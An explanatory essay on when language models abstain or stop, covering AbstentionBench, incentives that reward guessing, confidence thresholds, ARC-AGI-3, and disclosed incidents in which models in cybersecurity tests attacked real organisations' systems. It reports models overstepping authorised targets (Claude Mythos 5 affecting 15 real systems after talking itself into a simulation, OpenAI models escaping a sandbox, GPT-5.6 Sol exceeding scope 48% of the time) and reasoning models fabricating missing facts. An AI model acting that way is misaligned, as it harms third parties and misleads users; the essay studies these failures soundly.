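*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or don't make clear what the user wants. Some ask about things that may have changed since training, and these are the closest to novelty in the sense used for cars. The researchers also made new unanswerable questions by deleting background information from maths and science problems.

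A response counted as abstaining if it refused to answer, expressed uncertainty, asked for the missing fact or pointed out the false premise. Another language model judged each response, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknown facts to nearly zero on a dataset of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better, even across versions of Meta's Llama ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

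The researchers then compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. The models often made up the missing information. Letting one of them reason at greater length made its answers to solvable problems more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

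The written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. In these cases, the models had a useful warning signal but didn't act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) increased abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals. They doubt that this fixes the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty, but the result suggests that the models could abstain more than they did by default.

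These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison of reasoning models covers only two pairs. They show that better reasoning doesn't automatically improve abstention, but not how current models would score.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models make things up because of how developers train and score them. The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so neither a person nor a model can work out an unknown birthday from other birthdays.

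They prove a lower limit on how often a pretrained model will produce false statements, even if its training text contains none:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false. $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the model misjudges statements in an equal mix of true ones and random false ones. The model counts as judging a statement "valid" if it gives it more than a certain probability. $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones. For a birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so this term is about 0.5%. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the statements in which it has 80% confidence are true. So if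 a well-calibrated model misjudges 10% of birthday statements, at least about 19% of those it generates will be false.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a related limit. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This doesn't make false answers inevitable, because a model could reply "I don't know". In the second part of the argument, Kalai and colleagues explain why later training doesn't teach it to do so more often. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it replies "I don't know" to the others and 70 on average if it guesses.

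They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t$$

With a target of 50%, a model loses one point for each wrong answer. The model that guesses now averages 60 + 10 − 30 = 40 points, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

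The calculation shows that common benchmarks reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of models' overconfidence this explains. Developers can penalise false answers in their own training even if public benchmarks do not. One result in *AbstentionBench* does fit the argument. Kirichenko and colleagues tracked the model Tülu 3 across its training stages and found that abstention got worse in the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

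A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is informative. If a model is 95% confident in a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question, it will still answer when the confidence target is 90%. Better scoring can therefore make a model act on its doubts, but it can't make the model doubt an answer it is wrongly confident in.

### Does confidence control what models do?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined when OpenAI's GPT-4o chose not to answer. The model's confidence predicted its choices much better than question difficulty did. When its confidence rose by 10 percentage points, it became about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. It abstained half of the time when its confidence was about 77%. The other models tested behaved in a broadly similar way.

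The formula from Kalai and colleagues gives a threshold of 77% when a wrong answer does about 3.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That threshold may be sensible for trivia, but it would be far too low for an action that could injure someone.

Developers can also add a threshold for answering without changing the model. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use a variant of conformal prediction to decide which of a model's answers to withhold. Their method guarantees a minimum probability that the system will answer and a minimum probability that its answer will be correct. In their experiments, 75% of the answers it gave were correct. They chose this approach partly because training a model to admit ignorance can make it too cautious. But as with the robots that ask for help, the guarantee doesn't extend to new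 kinds of question.

Published rankings show little of this behaviour. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model with 85% accuracy that declines 5% of questions behaves differently from one with the same accuracy that declines 40%, but leaderboards don't distinguish them. It also identifies a harder problem. A question with a missing fact is unanswerable for every model, but a question about an obscure fact is unanswerable only for models that never learned it, so test designers would need a separate answer key for each model. Nobody has a good way to produce one. The same difficulty arises for cars when novelty is defined relative to the agent.

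### Coping with new games

Coping with a new situation and recognising it as new are separate abilities, and a system can have either without the other. ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests the ability to cope. In each of its games, a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell. It is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

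The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games. They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two completed every level. The games used for the official scores are private.

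For each level that a model completes, its score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the number a typical successful person took. A model that needs 100 actions where a person needs ten scores 1% for that level. Later levels count more, because players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to compare different companies' models on equal terms. It scored 99.9% with another harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

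The gap between the two scores shows how much performance depends on memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Low scores therefore don't always mean that a model can't learn a new game. High scores may also partly reflect preparation, because developers have had 25 public games to study since March. The private games are deliberately different but have the same format.

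Even so, this is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat what was in their training data. Astra also detected some of its own mistakes. In a separate trial where it could write programs, it wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened in a maze-like game. Surprise detectors in world models work on the same principle.

But Astra's goal was always to keep playing. People had solved every game, a wrong move harmed nobody, and the model gained nothing by stopping or asking. A model that would never stop could therefore get a perfect score. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

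### When a test turned out to be real

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a case where stopping would have been right. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that ran the tests with it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

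Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Anthropic's tests, the connection was open from the start.

A realistic target was not a clear sign of a live system, because such tests often imitate real companies in detail. But stronger signs appeared in all three incidents, and the three models involved responded differently:

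- **Claude Opus 4.7** eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four because of what it had recognised.
- **Claude Mythos 5** reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if it was on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead, and its actions affected 15 real systems. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised from the obstacles along the way that this was no longer just a test.
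- **An internal research model** treated its targets as simulated for most of the run. It stopped when it found that a system it had already entered had no connection to the exercise.

Mythos 5 noticed that something was unfamiliar. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and the computers' clocks showed 2026. It took both as evidence that someone had staged the environment. But a model's training data always end before it is deployed, so a later date than it expects is normal on a real system. A novelty detector might have raised an alarm without preventing the attack, because the model already had an explanation for anything strange.

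The model didn't need to be sure that the target was real to have a reason to pause. Suppose it starts with a 0.1% probability that the target is real, because the prompt describes a simulation, and then finds a sign that is ten times as likely on a real system as in a test. The probability rises to about 1%. A simulation is still much more likely, but if a mistake is 500 times as bad as asking, as in the earlier example of a car with a helper, the model should ask whenever the probability is above 0.2%.

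Only the newest model stopped, which Anthropic sees as a possible pattern, but it warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models also faced different evidence, so the newest one may have found a clearer sign. Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to the faulty setup and says a prompt explaining which systems were in scope would probably have prevented them. That is plausible, and writing such a prompt would be much simpler than improving the model's judgement, but it would work only for misunderstandings that the testers foresee.

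### What developers ask of their models

Claude's constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because judgement can adapt to new situations, whereas rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic therefore explains the reasons for its guidance, hoping that models will apply those reasons in cases the guidance doesn't cover. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic also acknowledges that the constitution will probably be unclear or even contradictory in places.

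This approach relies on judgement generalising to unfamiliar situations, which is where a trained model is least dependable. The constitution favours clear rules when errors would be very serious or when a model's judgement may not be robust enough. Both conditions seem to hold when a model is attacking a system that might be real. The model could follow a rule to stop and ask at the first serious sign of a live target without having to settle whether it was in a simulation.

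In March 2026, OpenAI explained that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec, its guidance document, and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. When instructions leave something open, a model working on a task should fill in the details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The chain of command would have helped little in Anthropic's tests, because the instructions described the situation wrongly. Controlling real-world effects would have helped if the model had considered that its actions might have any.

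There is some evidence that training can improve this behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This test is closer than ARC-AGI-3 to the ability in question, because the right response may be to give up. But OpenAI was testing its own product for a kind of failure it already knew about. By the rule of three, even 100 independent trials without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of 3% on tasks of the same kind, and they would put no limit on the rate in situations unlike those in the test.
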